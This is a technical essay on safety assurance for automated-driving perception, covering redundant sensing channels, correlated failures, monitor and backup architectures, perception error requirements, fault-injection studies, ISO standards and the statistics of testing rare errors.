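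A disagreement between the two models shows that one is wrong but not which. If the car brakes at every disagreement, it brakes for both models' false positives. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) builds on an earlier design in which RSS, the following-distance rules, checked the plan and an occupancy grid checked perception. It reports that its monitor reliably detects speed and position errors large enough to be dangerous, with few false alarms. But it addresses only detection, so a designer still has to decide what the car should do when the monitor detects an error.

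### The arithmetic of two perception channels

A designer can have several perception subsystems contribute to one world model instead of maintaining two models. Engineers call the subsystems diverse if they differ in sensors, software or training data. Designers hope that diverse subsystems will rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose each of two channels misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the car responds if either reports one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million times (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). If the channels share 1 per cent of their misses, this happens about once in a million times (10⁻⁶), or a hundred times as often. Engineers call these shared misses common-cause failures because one cause, such as thick fog or a van in the way, makes both channels fail.

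Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive the general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

A correlation of 0 means that the failures are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always coincide. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares. With p at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

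| Correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | About 1 in a million | 99 times |
| 0.25 | About 1 in 40,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 17,000 | 1.7 times |

Making each channel more reliable helps less when their failures are correlated. If both channels become ten times more reliable, the pair becomes a hundred times more reliable if their failures are independent, but only about ten times more reliable if their failures have a correlation of 0.01.

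Error rates also depend on how the car combines the channels. If it responds when either channel reports a pedestrian, false alarms roughly double because it responds to the false positives of both. If it responds only when both detect one, false alarms become rare, but it misses about 2 pedestrians in 10,000. A majority vote among three independent channels reduces both kinds of error, with a miss rate of about 3p², or 3 in 100 million. As with two channels, shared failures make the vote less reliable.

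### How often neural networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on small image-recognition tasks, using handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. When both networks used the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.66. Using a different network design made hardly any difference.

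They then tried to train the networks to make different mistakes, by penalising a network for repeating its partner's errors. This reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but also reduced average accuracy on the letters from over 91 per cent to about 72 per cent. Gentler training brought the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different inputs worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25 when five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle. This suggests, as one would expect, that using separate sensors helps more than using separate software for the same sensor. But these were simple networks with error rates of roughly 10 to 35 per cent, and a car's perception must fail far less often. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ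 much more than two views of a digit do. The correlation between real sensors could therefore be far lower.

Low correlation is hard to prove even where it exists. If each channel gets through about 37,000 cases without missing a pedestrian, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that neither misses more than 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates to estimate how often both channels miss the same pedestrian is then justified only if the correlation is also around 10⁻⁴ or less. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, which here means roughly 300 million cases.

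A weaker claim has the same problem. To show that the channels share no more than 1 per cent of their misses, an engineer would need about 300 misses by one channel, with the other detecting the pedestrian each time. If a channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about 3 million cases. A direct test needs the same number of cases to show that the pair misses no more than one pedestrian in a million, so measuring the correlation saves no testing. Using diverse channels reduces the testing needed only if the engineer has some other reason to believe that their failures are unrelated.

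### Mobileye's case for separate sensing channels

Mobileye argues that sensors based on different physics provide such a reason. The company's original RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), accepts that no realistic set of sensors will give the exact state of the road, and proposes validating the sensing subsystems separately. It distinguishes misses (false negatives) from ghosts (false positives) and aims for about one dangerous error per 10⁹ hours. Nobody can drive that many test hours for each software version. But if two subsystems fail independently, each can make a dangerous miss about once in 32,000 hours, because 32,000 squared is about 10⁹. A test fleet can drive several times 32,000 hours in a year.

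Jha and colleagues partly support the premise. They see no reason to assume that networks interpreting data from the same sensor fail independently, but they find it plausible that different kinds of sensors do. Radar, for instance, does not depend on daylight, so it still works when it is too dark for a camera.

A second argument in Mobileye's favour is that most perception errors cause no collision. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has Mobileye co-authors, calculates how often a perception error would coincide with a critical driving situation. It concludes from recorded traffic on German motorways that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to average a million hours between collisions. Perception can therefore fail more often than the car is allowed to crash. The paper also states that comprehensive safety solutions for perception are still missing.

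Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they argue that nobody can feasibly validate that the components' failures are independent, and that there are no strong reasons to believe they are. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and all the channels may then fail at once. The Cruise accident is their example. Developers can't exhaust the hard cases by adding more of them to the training data, because there seem to be very many kinds and each is rare. Bloomfield and Rushby do think engineers can validate modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent.

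Mobileye's arithmetic is correct, and its argument for using different sensors is stronger than one for using different networks would be. But the argument requires that the channels share no more than about one dangerous miss in 32,000, and the physics of the sensors alone cannot establish that. Neither a camera nor lidar can see a pedestrian hidden behind a van. An out-of-date map or mislabelled training data can also cause shared errors in software that reads different sensors.

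The argument also requires the channels to stay separate until each has made its own detections. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that a single network that fuses data from all the sensors can only be tested directly. Such a network may be more accurate than separate ones, as Waymo's choice of learned fusion suggests, but it leaves the assurance engineer with one channel to test rather than two or three.

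### Using diversity to protect the backup from overuse

The safety argument does not have to depend entirely on diversity. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the alternative to the three layers of protection in nuclear power stations. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If conditions begin to drift, a limitation system brings them back within a safe range while the plant keeps operating. If that fails, an assured shutdown system stops the plant. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

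In a car, the main driving software would correspond to the control system, a safety layer with diverse learned perception to the limitation system, and conventional emergency functions to the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an object in the road. The main software classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup detects only an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A safety layer that also detects only an unclassified obstruction, but from farther away, could change lanes in time.

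The middle safety layer needs much less assurance than Mobileye's argument requires. If the main software would trigger the backup once in 1,000 hours, and the safety layer resolves three in four of those situations, the backup acts once in 4,000 hours. This fourfold reduction adds almost nothing to a claim of one failure in 100 million, but passengers would notice that emergency braking was less frequent.

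*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for perception. Several learned models interpret the surroundings and a voting component compares their results, so that no model can cause a failure alone. A separate path without machine learning provides a fallback.

The safety case still depends on the backup, which has all the limits of emergency braking. If the backup cannot detect a car approaching from the side at an intersection, only the weakly assured layers above it protect against that hazard. Diversity makes the backup intervene less often but does not enable it to cover more kinds of hazard.

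### Different backups for different conditions

In their last architecture, Bloomfield and Rushby try to improve the backup. No single set of conventional functions suits every road, so they propose several, each for a narrow set of operating conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, the backup might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and respond by reducing speed. Each backup would have a simpler task than a general-purpose backup, so it should produce fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly.

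The car then needs a detector that recognises the current conditions and selects the matching backup. If the detector mistook a traffic jam for an open motorway, the car would have the wrong backup just as it needed to brake. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the detector to be assured, but they think its task may be simple enough for conventional software or for learned software that can credibly be trusted.

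Whether that is right probably depends on how the designer draws the boundaries. The car can use a map and a positioning system to determine that it is on a motorway, and it can easily measure its own speed. But it would have to perceive fog, roadworks or a crowd leaving a stadium, which brings back the original problem. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural networks from its method of detecting unfamiliar conditions because a learned detector would need its own training and assurance, and even its own operational design domain.

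Designers who use micro-ODDs should therefore prefer conditions that are easy to detect over conditions that are natural to describe. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that the domains would follow from what the backups can reliably detect and do, and might not match conventional domains.

### Driving systems without an explicit world model

Several of the eight architectures need a world model that a guard can read. An end-to-end driving system may not have one, because a single network turns sensor data into a planned path, and whatever it represents about the surroundings stays in its internal numbers. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites AutoVLA, a 2025 system that interprets the scene and generates the path within one model.

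Jha and colleagues accept that a car without a guard could use such internal numbers as its world model, but a guard needs a model that represents pedestrians fairly directly.

A guard on an end-to-end system can still reject a path that requires impossible steering or exceeds the speed limit. With a map and a position estimate, it can also check that the path stays on the road. None of these checks involves other road users. A conventional emergency-braking backup also works as before, because it never used the planner's model. The developer can give the guard a separate learned perception subsystem so that it can check the path against pedestrians and vehicles well in advance. This requires building and assuring the kind of object detection that the end-to-end network was supposed to make unnecessary.

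Training the driving network to output a list of objects alongside the path would take fewer resources and let the guard check the path against the list, but the list would be weak evidence about the street. The network may not have used the list to plan the path, and both outputs come from the same internal representation, so if that representation misses a pedestrian, both outputs probably will too. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that once a learned representation has left out a hidden area or a conflicting road user, no later risk assessment can reliably reconstruct it. They want the learned model to inform safety checks but remain separate from the component that enforces safety limits.

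Developers can combine learned components with an explicit model. Waymo's software, for instance, is heavily learned but keeps objects and road layout explicit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) recommends a similar approach for autonomous systems in general, in which large pretrained networks help build an explicit world model but do not control the vehicle directly.

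Under their proposal, each entry in the model, such as a pedestrian, would also include the supporting evidence, the place and time for which the entry is valid, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which the detection is reliable. If those conditions no longer hold, perception should report "unknown" instead of its best guess. A monitor could then switch from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one. This would partly solve the problem with guards that rely on a shared model, because the guard would at least receive a signal when perception is uncertain. It would not help if perception missed a pedestrian with complete confidence.

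The proposal is a research agenda and reports no tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions will produce errors in an explicit model too, and they want designers to check the model rather than treat it as ground truth. Making the model explicit lets other software compare it with a second sensor while the car is driving, though it does not make perception more accurate. It also leaves a record that investigators can read after a crash, as the NTSB did in Tempe.

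## Deciding which perception errors matter

Whichever architecture a designer chooses, the car depends on some perception that will make errors. Many of these errors, such as mistaking a beech for an oak, don't affect safety. Before anyone can measure perception usefully, developers have to decide which errors could hurt people, and how large or frequent those errors are allowed to be.

### Errors that change what is safe to do

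A perception error matters if it stops the world model from being safely approximate, in the sense of Jha and colleagues. This happens only when the error makes an unsafe action look safe. An error that merely makes safe actions look dangerous leaves the car slower or more hesitant.

Whether an error passes the test can depend on the car's speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 36 metres to stop. At 5 m/s it needs less than 6 metres. If perception misses a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead, the faster car may already be too close to stop, while the slower one has almost five more seconds to detect her.

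Cautious errors are also easy to misjudge, because an error that is cautious for one action can be dangerous for another. Suppose the model places a cyclist two metres nearer than she is. This is harmless while the car follows her, but if the car overtakes and pulls back in, she is two metres further forward than the model shows, and the car pulls into her. When the model misplaces an object, it treats the space the object really occupies as free. To be cautious for every action, the model has to enlarge the object until it covers everywhere the cyclist might be.

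### The cost of caution

Even a model that fills the whole road with obstacles is safely approximate, because no action looks safe in it, so no unsafe action does. The car must still act in that case, and it usually brakes.

Unnecessary braking can also cause accidents. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) treats the false detection of a stop sign as a safety concern because an unexpected stop makes rear-end collisions more likely and can provoke other drivers to overtake suddenly. If the driver behind copies the car's braking after a reaction time t, the gap between them shrinks by t multiplied by the speed the car has lost. If the car brakes from 25 m/s to a standstill and the driver behind takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 25 metres, so a driver following more closely than that hits the car.

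Developers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the confidence score at which the software accepts a detected object. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, faced this trade-off when they built a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator, together with its complete safety case. They found that the formula for choosing between trained models already contained the essential trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. They also warn that simulated training data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the scenes without a pedestrian. Developers need these scenes to show that the car won't brake when no pedestrian is there.

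### Kinds of error and how long they last

Each kind of error is dangerous in different circumstances.

| Kind of error | Example | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is absent from the model | The car is about to use the space she is in |
| False object | A cloud of steam appears as a wall | Another vehicle is close behind |
| Wrong position | A cyclist appears two metres too near | The car pulls back in after overtaking |
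| Wrong speed | A stationary car appears to be moving | The car calculates too short a gap |
| Wrong class | A pedestrian appears as "other" | The predicted path depends on the class, as in Tempe |
| Delay | The model shows where a crossing car was half a second ago | At 15 m/s, the crossing car is 7.5 metres further on |

How long a perception error lasts matters as much as what kind of error it is. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division of hardware and software faults into transient, intermittent and permanent. A transient fault might be a single bit in the sensor data flipped by electromagnetic interference, an intermittent fault might be a loose lidar connection that fails whenever it gets hot, and a permanent fault might be an overheated processor that gives wrong results until someone replaces it. A learned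 detector can also have a lasting fault with no broken part, such as failing to detect one kind of object every time it appears.

A tracker can bridge a miss of a tenth of a second by carrying the object forward from its last known position, but it has no position to work from if the object has been missed since it first came into view. Duration also matters for false objects. If a phantom makes the car brake at 8 m/s² for half a second, the car loses 4 m/s, and the gap to a following driver with a one-second reaction time shrinks by 4 metres, compared with 25 metres for a longer-lasting phantom.

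### From a pedestrian at a crossing to half a metre

A requirement for perception starts from a hazard, such as a car hitting someone on a pedestrian crossing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method developed at the University of York, gives an example of a requirement that might follow from such a hazard. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

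At 15 m/s, with the braking figures above, stopping takes 36 of the 50 metres. The remaining 14 metres give perception about a second, or ten images at ten per second, to confirm what it has detected.

The requirement must also state how large an error still counts as a "correct position". In an invented example, the planned path leaves 1.2 metres between the side of the car and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The engineers want at least 0.5 metres to remain in the worst case and allow 0.2 metres for errors in steering and localisation. That leaves 0.5 metres for perception error, measured across the road. Along the road, where the car has 14 metres to spare, the engineers could tolerate a larger error.

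The guidance adds that engineers may take other components into account when setting requirements for the learned detector. If a conventional sensor also detects pedestrians, the learned detector may need to meet a weaker requirement, but only to the extent that the two do not fail together. Engineers can also take a human supervisor into account, provided they allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

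Hawkins derives requirements for stop signs in a similar way. Dividing the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The car's speed and braking then determine how far away it must detect the sign. The resulting requirements are that the detector finds a stop sign in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it, places it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and reports a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of images. The position limit is looser than for the pedestrian because the hazard here is that the car might obey a sign meant for another road.

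A requirement should also limit how long an error lasts. If the 95 per cent figure is an average over all images, a detector could meet it by finding 19 of every 20 signs in every image and never finding the twentieth. On a route with 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car with that detector would miss 25 of them. A detector that misses a sign in one image in twenty, at random, would also score 95 per cent but would hardly ever miss a sign completely. Limiting the number of consecutive images in which a detector may miss the same sign would rule out the first detector but not the second.

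### Finding the conditions that disturb vision

Once developers have decided which errors matter, they need to know what might cause them. One systematic method adapts hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which engineers devised in the early 1970s for chemical plants. A team combines an item, one of its parameters and a guide word, and asks what the combination would mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (item) with too much (guide word) flow (parameter). It adds that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so the method needs adapting.

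CV-HAZOP combines terms to identify possible hazards for computer vision. For example, "light source", "intensity" and "too much" might suggest a low sun shining straight into the camera. "Lens", "transparency" and "less" might suggest a raindrop on the lens, and "pedestrians", "number" and "more" might suggest a crowd in which people block one another from view. The procedure is useful because it prompts people to consider combinations they would not have thought of unaided.

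The result is a catalogue of situations known to cause trouble for vision software. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends using it to judge how thorough a set of test data is. If the test images include no low sun, for instance, developers can find the gap by checking the images against the catalogue. They can fill such gaps with artificial images, but the paper warns that images which look realistic to a person may still differ from camera data in ways that make the test results meaningless.

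It is feasible to cover each entry once but not to cover their combinations, a problem that *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes as a combinatorial explosion. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations.

The CV-HAZOP catalogue lists conditions that can disturb computer vision, but developers still have to connect each entry to a hazard. Low sun could be fatal if it hides someone on a crossing, but matters little if it hides a bus shelter. Developers are meant to assign a criticality to each entry and measure coverage by criticality as well as by number of entries.

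### Why benchmark scores hide dangerous errors

The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision. Software matches each reported box to a labelled one and counts the detection as correct if the two overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold might be 0.5. Precision is the fraction of reported objects that are real, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence required to report an object raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises the resulting precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision is the mean over all classes.

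The calculation uses no information about the car. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 pedestrians out of 1,000 and otherwise behave identically. They get the same score even if one misses people on a far pavement behind a fence and the other misses people stepping into the car's lane.

The overlap rule is no better at picking out dangerous position errors. If the detector places a 16-metre lorry four metres too far ahead, the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, share 12 metres of a combined 20. That is an overlap of 0.6, so the detection counts as correct. Placing the lorry four metres too near gives the same overlap, although only the first error might lead the car to brake too late. If the detector places a pedestrian's half-metre box half a metre off in either direction, the boxes don't overlap and the detection counts as a miss, even if the car leaves her ample room.

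Burton (2024), in *Safety under uncertainty*, made the contribution of popular machine-learning metrics to a safety argument one of the themes of a keynote lecture. A metric that does contribute has to weight errors by their consequences. If errors of kind k occur λ_k times an hour and each has a probability h_k of causing harm, the expected number of harmful events per hour is

$$H = \sum_k \lambda_k h_k$$

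In this sum, a hundred misses an hour, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm, count for less than one miss an hour with a one-in-a-million chance. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* suggests a simpler step in the same direction, setting separate performance targets for different conditions, such as night or rain. Developers can estimate λ by counting errors, at least when the errors are common. h is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the car and the surrounding traffic.

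### Injecting errors at an intersection

Nascimento and colleagues estimated the consequences of perception errors by injecting them into the perception output of a simulated car and observing what the car did. The car had to cross a one-way street while five vehicles with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. Its control software searched for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to cross through it. They ran 8,695 simulations with only ordinary sensor error and 9,661 in which they could also inject one of six errors. They varied the injected error's details, its probability (from 1 to 50 per cent) and whether it was intermittent or permanent.

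About 1 per cent of the ordinary runs ended in a collision. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the odds in those runs. When collisions are this rare, a ratio of 5 means roughly five times as many collisions.

| Injected error | Collision odds relative to ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region on the left, 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
| All positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
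| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
| All distances scaled by the same random factor | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Effects varied widely within each kind of error. Rotating everything 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. Missing or inventing the first vehicle in the stream multiplied the odds by about six, while doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter. The longer delay tripled the odds, but the shorter one made no significant difference. The kind of error is therefore a poor guide to its danger without information about which object it affects and where that object is.

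The control software received only positions, which may explain why scaling the distances had little effect. If the software calculated speeds from successive positions, doubling every distance also doubled every speed, so the predicted arrival times stayed correct.

At error probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from those in ordinary runs, but at 50 per cent they were 8.53 times as high. Permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. This comparison understates the effect of persistence, because far fewer runs contained a permanent error. The simulator decided at random about 70 times a second whether an intermittent error occurred, so nearly every run had one at some point. It made that decision only once for a permanent error, at the start, so on average only about 18 per cent of the runs had one. If the runs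 without the error collided at the ordinary rate, roughly 15 to 20 per cent of those with a permanent error must have ended in a collision.

The same calculation casts doubt on another of the study's results. Nascimento and colleagues report that injected errors reduced the average minimum distance to the nearest vehicle by 1.60 metres, from 8.62 metres, and that permanent errors reduced it by 1.73 metres. If the 18 per cent of runs that contained an error accounted for the whole 1.73-metre reduction, the minimum distance in those runs would have had to fall by an average of about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62 metres. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must therefore explain at least part of the drop. The collision figures look sounder because the odds of a collision stay near the ordinary level when errors are rare and rise as errors become more common.

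The study covers one intersection and a deliberately simple controller, and its authors do not expect the numbers to carry over to other settings. It probably understates how much phantoms in particular matter, because all five other vehicles were on the crossing street, where none could hit the car from behind, and a run in which the car stopped and never crossed counted as collision-free.

### Where an overlooked hazard does most harm

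In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) ask in which driving conditions perception failures do the most damage. Their model treats a journey as a random sequence of eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking for a hazard or not. They took the rates of moving between states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads, then calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving.

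When perception missed 1 hazard in 1,000, the probability was about 0.1 per cent for a serious accident and 0.12 per cent for a minor one. Fast driving between intersections contributed most to serious accidents, followed by fast driving through intersections. At low speed, driving through intersections contributed more than driving between them. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

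The model behind that ranking covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and classes every accident below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor. A car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h can easily kill them, so a developer of city taxis could not use the ranking unchanged.

The model also suggests that errors in driving policy (the planner and its guard) matter more than errors in perception. A policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, with perfect perception, gave a 1.2 per cent probability of a serious accident. The support for this result is thin, because the figures imply that only about one overlooked hazard in 400,000 leads to an accident. In the traffic data, a car driving fast between intersections begins braking for a hazard at a rate of about 170 times an hour. Even at 100 hazards an hour, perception that overlooks 1 in 1,000 would overlook about 900 in 9,100 hours, yet the overall accident probability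 is about 0.2 per cent.

Most of these hazards are ordinary slowing traffic, so nearly all of the oversights may be harmless. But the researchers assumed values for the accident rates that follow an oversight, and they acknowledge that such rates might be impossible to measure accurately. In the perception experiment, they also assumed that no accident happens while a hazard is overlooked. That may be why they find the length of the delay unimportant, although a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision at Nascimento's intersection.

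### What the ISO standards ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, ISO 21448 with hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 with artificial intelligence. Slides by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs date the latest editions to 2018, 2022 and 2024, and research published in 2026 still cites them. According to the slides, the question under ISO 26262 is whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, and the question under ISO 21448 is whether the specified function is safe enough.

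ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen, and whether a driver could control it. The ratings determine how rigorous the development has to be.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this procedure, along with a similar one for cyberattacks, to camera perception. It assesses five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes, slow computation, opaque reasoning, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It rates poor generalisation and sensitivity to small changes as the most critical. The paper states that the ratings are the researchers' own judgement and are not based on incident data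 or a panel of experts.

The assessment rates a manoeuvre triggered by a false obstacle as less serious partly because a driver might regain control. For manipulated images, it assumes that no driver can take over, as in a fully driverless car. Applying that assumption to both cases would give false obstacles a more serious rating. The resulting safety goals are too vague for a tester to measure. One is to ensure reliable detection "in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios".

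A network can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. The standard requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, test known scenarios, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues observe that each organisation has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

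ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing the requirements for a detector. According to Hawkins, developers must trace every safety requirement for the AI system either to a requirement of the vehicle or to a possible cause of error, and must justify the set as a whole. They must also tell the team responsible for the rest of the vehicle about any requirement that the system fails to meet or meets only in some conditions. That team can then add another sensor or restrict where the vehicle drives.

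The figures for the stop-sign detector come from the developer's own analysis and hold only for the car it describes. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 60 metres to stop from 20 m/s and about 91 metres from 25 m/s, so 80 metres is enough only at the lower speed. A developer who raises the car's top speed has to derive the requirement again.

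## How much testing can show about rare perception errors

Suppose a developer requires a detector to miss no more than one pedestrian in a million. The developer can check this by running the detector on recorded encounters with pedestrians and counting the misses. The rarer the permitted error, the more encounters the test needs, and the result also depends on assumptions that driving data often violate.

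### How many encounters a target needs

If a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who observes no misses can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. The borderline value is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

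Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to three targets, assuming that a car meets 100 pedestrians an hour.

| Target miss rate | Encounters needed, with no misses | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 30 million hours |

A hundred cars driving day and night could complete 30,000 hours in under two weeks, but a thousand cars would need almost three and a half years to complete 30 million.

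Bloomfield and Rushby use a related rule for whole systems. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is that it has an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. The standard for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours. Under this rule, showing even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years.

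### Small numbers of failures

A large test usually produces a few misses, and the tester then needs a confidence interval, the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with that count. The usual formula, based on the bell curve, is inaccurate for small counts. With no misses, for example, it gives a range of zero width, as if the test had proved the detector perfect. An exact interval instead uses the actual probabilities of small counts. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5 per cent of the time.

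| Misses in a million encounters | Exact 95% interval for the rate, per million | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 million |

The last column shows how large the test would have to be if it produced the same number of misses. It uses a one-sided 5 per cent limit, as the rule of three does, because the tester only needs to rule out higher rates.

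One miss therefore lengthens the test by more than half. Salako and Zhao also find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. In practice, a developer who finds a dangerous miss will want to correct the software. Strictly, the count must then restart from zero, because test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021).

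### Why images from one drive are not separate trials

A camera that takes ten images a second records 300 images of a pedestrian as the car approaches her for 30 seconds. If the detector misses her in one image because of her dark coat, it will probably miss her in many of the others. Three million such images contain only 10,000 pedestrians. If the detector either finds or misses each person throughout, the test amounts to 10,000 trials. A perfect score then supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 3,300, rather than the 1 in a million that three million independent images would support.

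Counting each pedestrian once is better, but pedestrians encountered on the same drive still share the weather, the light and any dirt on the lens. If the misses cluster in a few drives, the number of drives is a better guide than the number of pedestrians to how much the test has shown.

Salako and Zhao studied how reliability claims change when test results may be correlated. They found that assuming independence is sometimes still the cautious choice, but that in some situations a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with some. A plausible explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may be one success repeated many times, whereas a few scattered failures show that results vary from trial to trial.

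### Differences between the test set and the street

The rule of three also assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the car will have on the street. In an invented example, night-time makes up 20 per cent of encounters on the street but only 5 per cent of the test set. The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night. Its miss rate is about 0.2 per cent on the test set but almost 0.5 per cent on the street. A tester who knows the true share of night-time encounters can correct for this by weighting the results, but weighting can't correct for a condition that the test set leaves out.

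Labelling errors can raise or lower the measured miss rate. If a label marks a pedestrian where there is only a poster, a correct detector appears to have missed someone. A person can review each apparent miss and remove these mistakes. It is more dangerous when the label and the detector both omit a real pedestrian, because the comparison shows no disagreement and nobody reviews the image. If the labels omit nine in ten of the people the detector misses, the measured miss rate is a tenth of the true one. This is a particular risk when other software produces the labels. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers often label training data this way because there is so much of it, and they do not consider such data high quality.

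Conditions can also change after the test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) observes that when a self-driving car moves to a new environment, assessors tend either to count all the earlier failure-free driving or to discard it. The paper proposes giving the earlier evidence partial weight and calculating a cautious bound from the combined evidence. Assessors still have to base the weight on an argument about how similar the two environments are.

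Even a representative test set may not reveal why a detector fails. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues trained a small network to detect pedestrians in street photographs, then masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. They found ten parts of the network that responded mainly to the lower body, active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases when it was visible and 5 to 25 per cent when it was masked. The network had learned to rely partly on legs, which parked cars and pushchairs often hide. Counting misses among partly hidden pedestrians would not have revealed this reliance. Burton and colleagues conclude that a test set can measure overall performance but may share the biases of the training data and omit rare, critical cases.

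### The mileage problem

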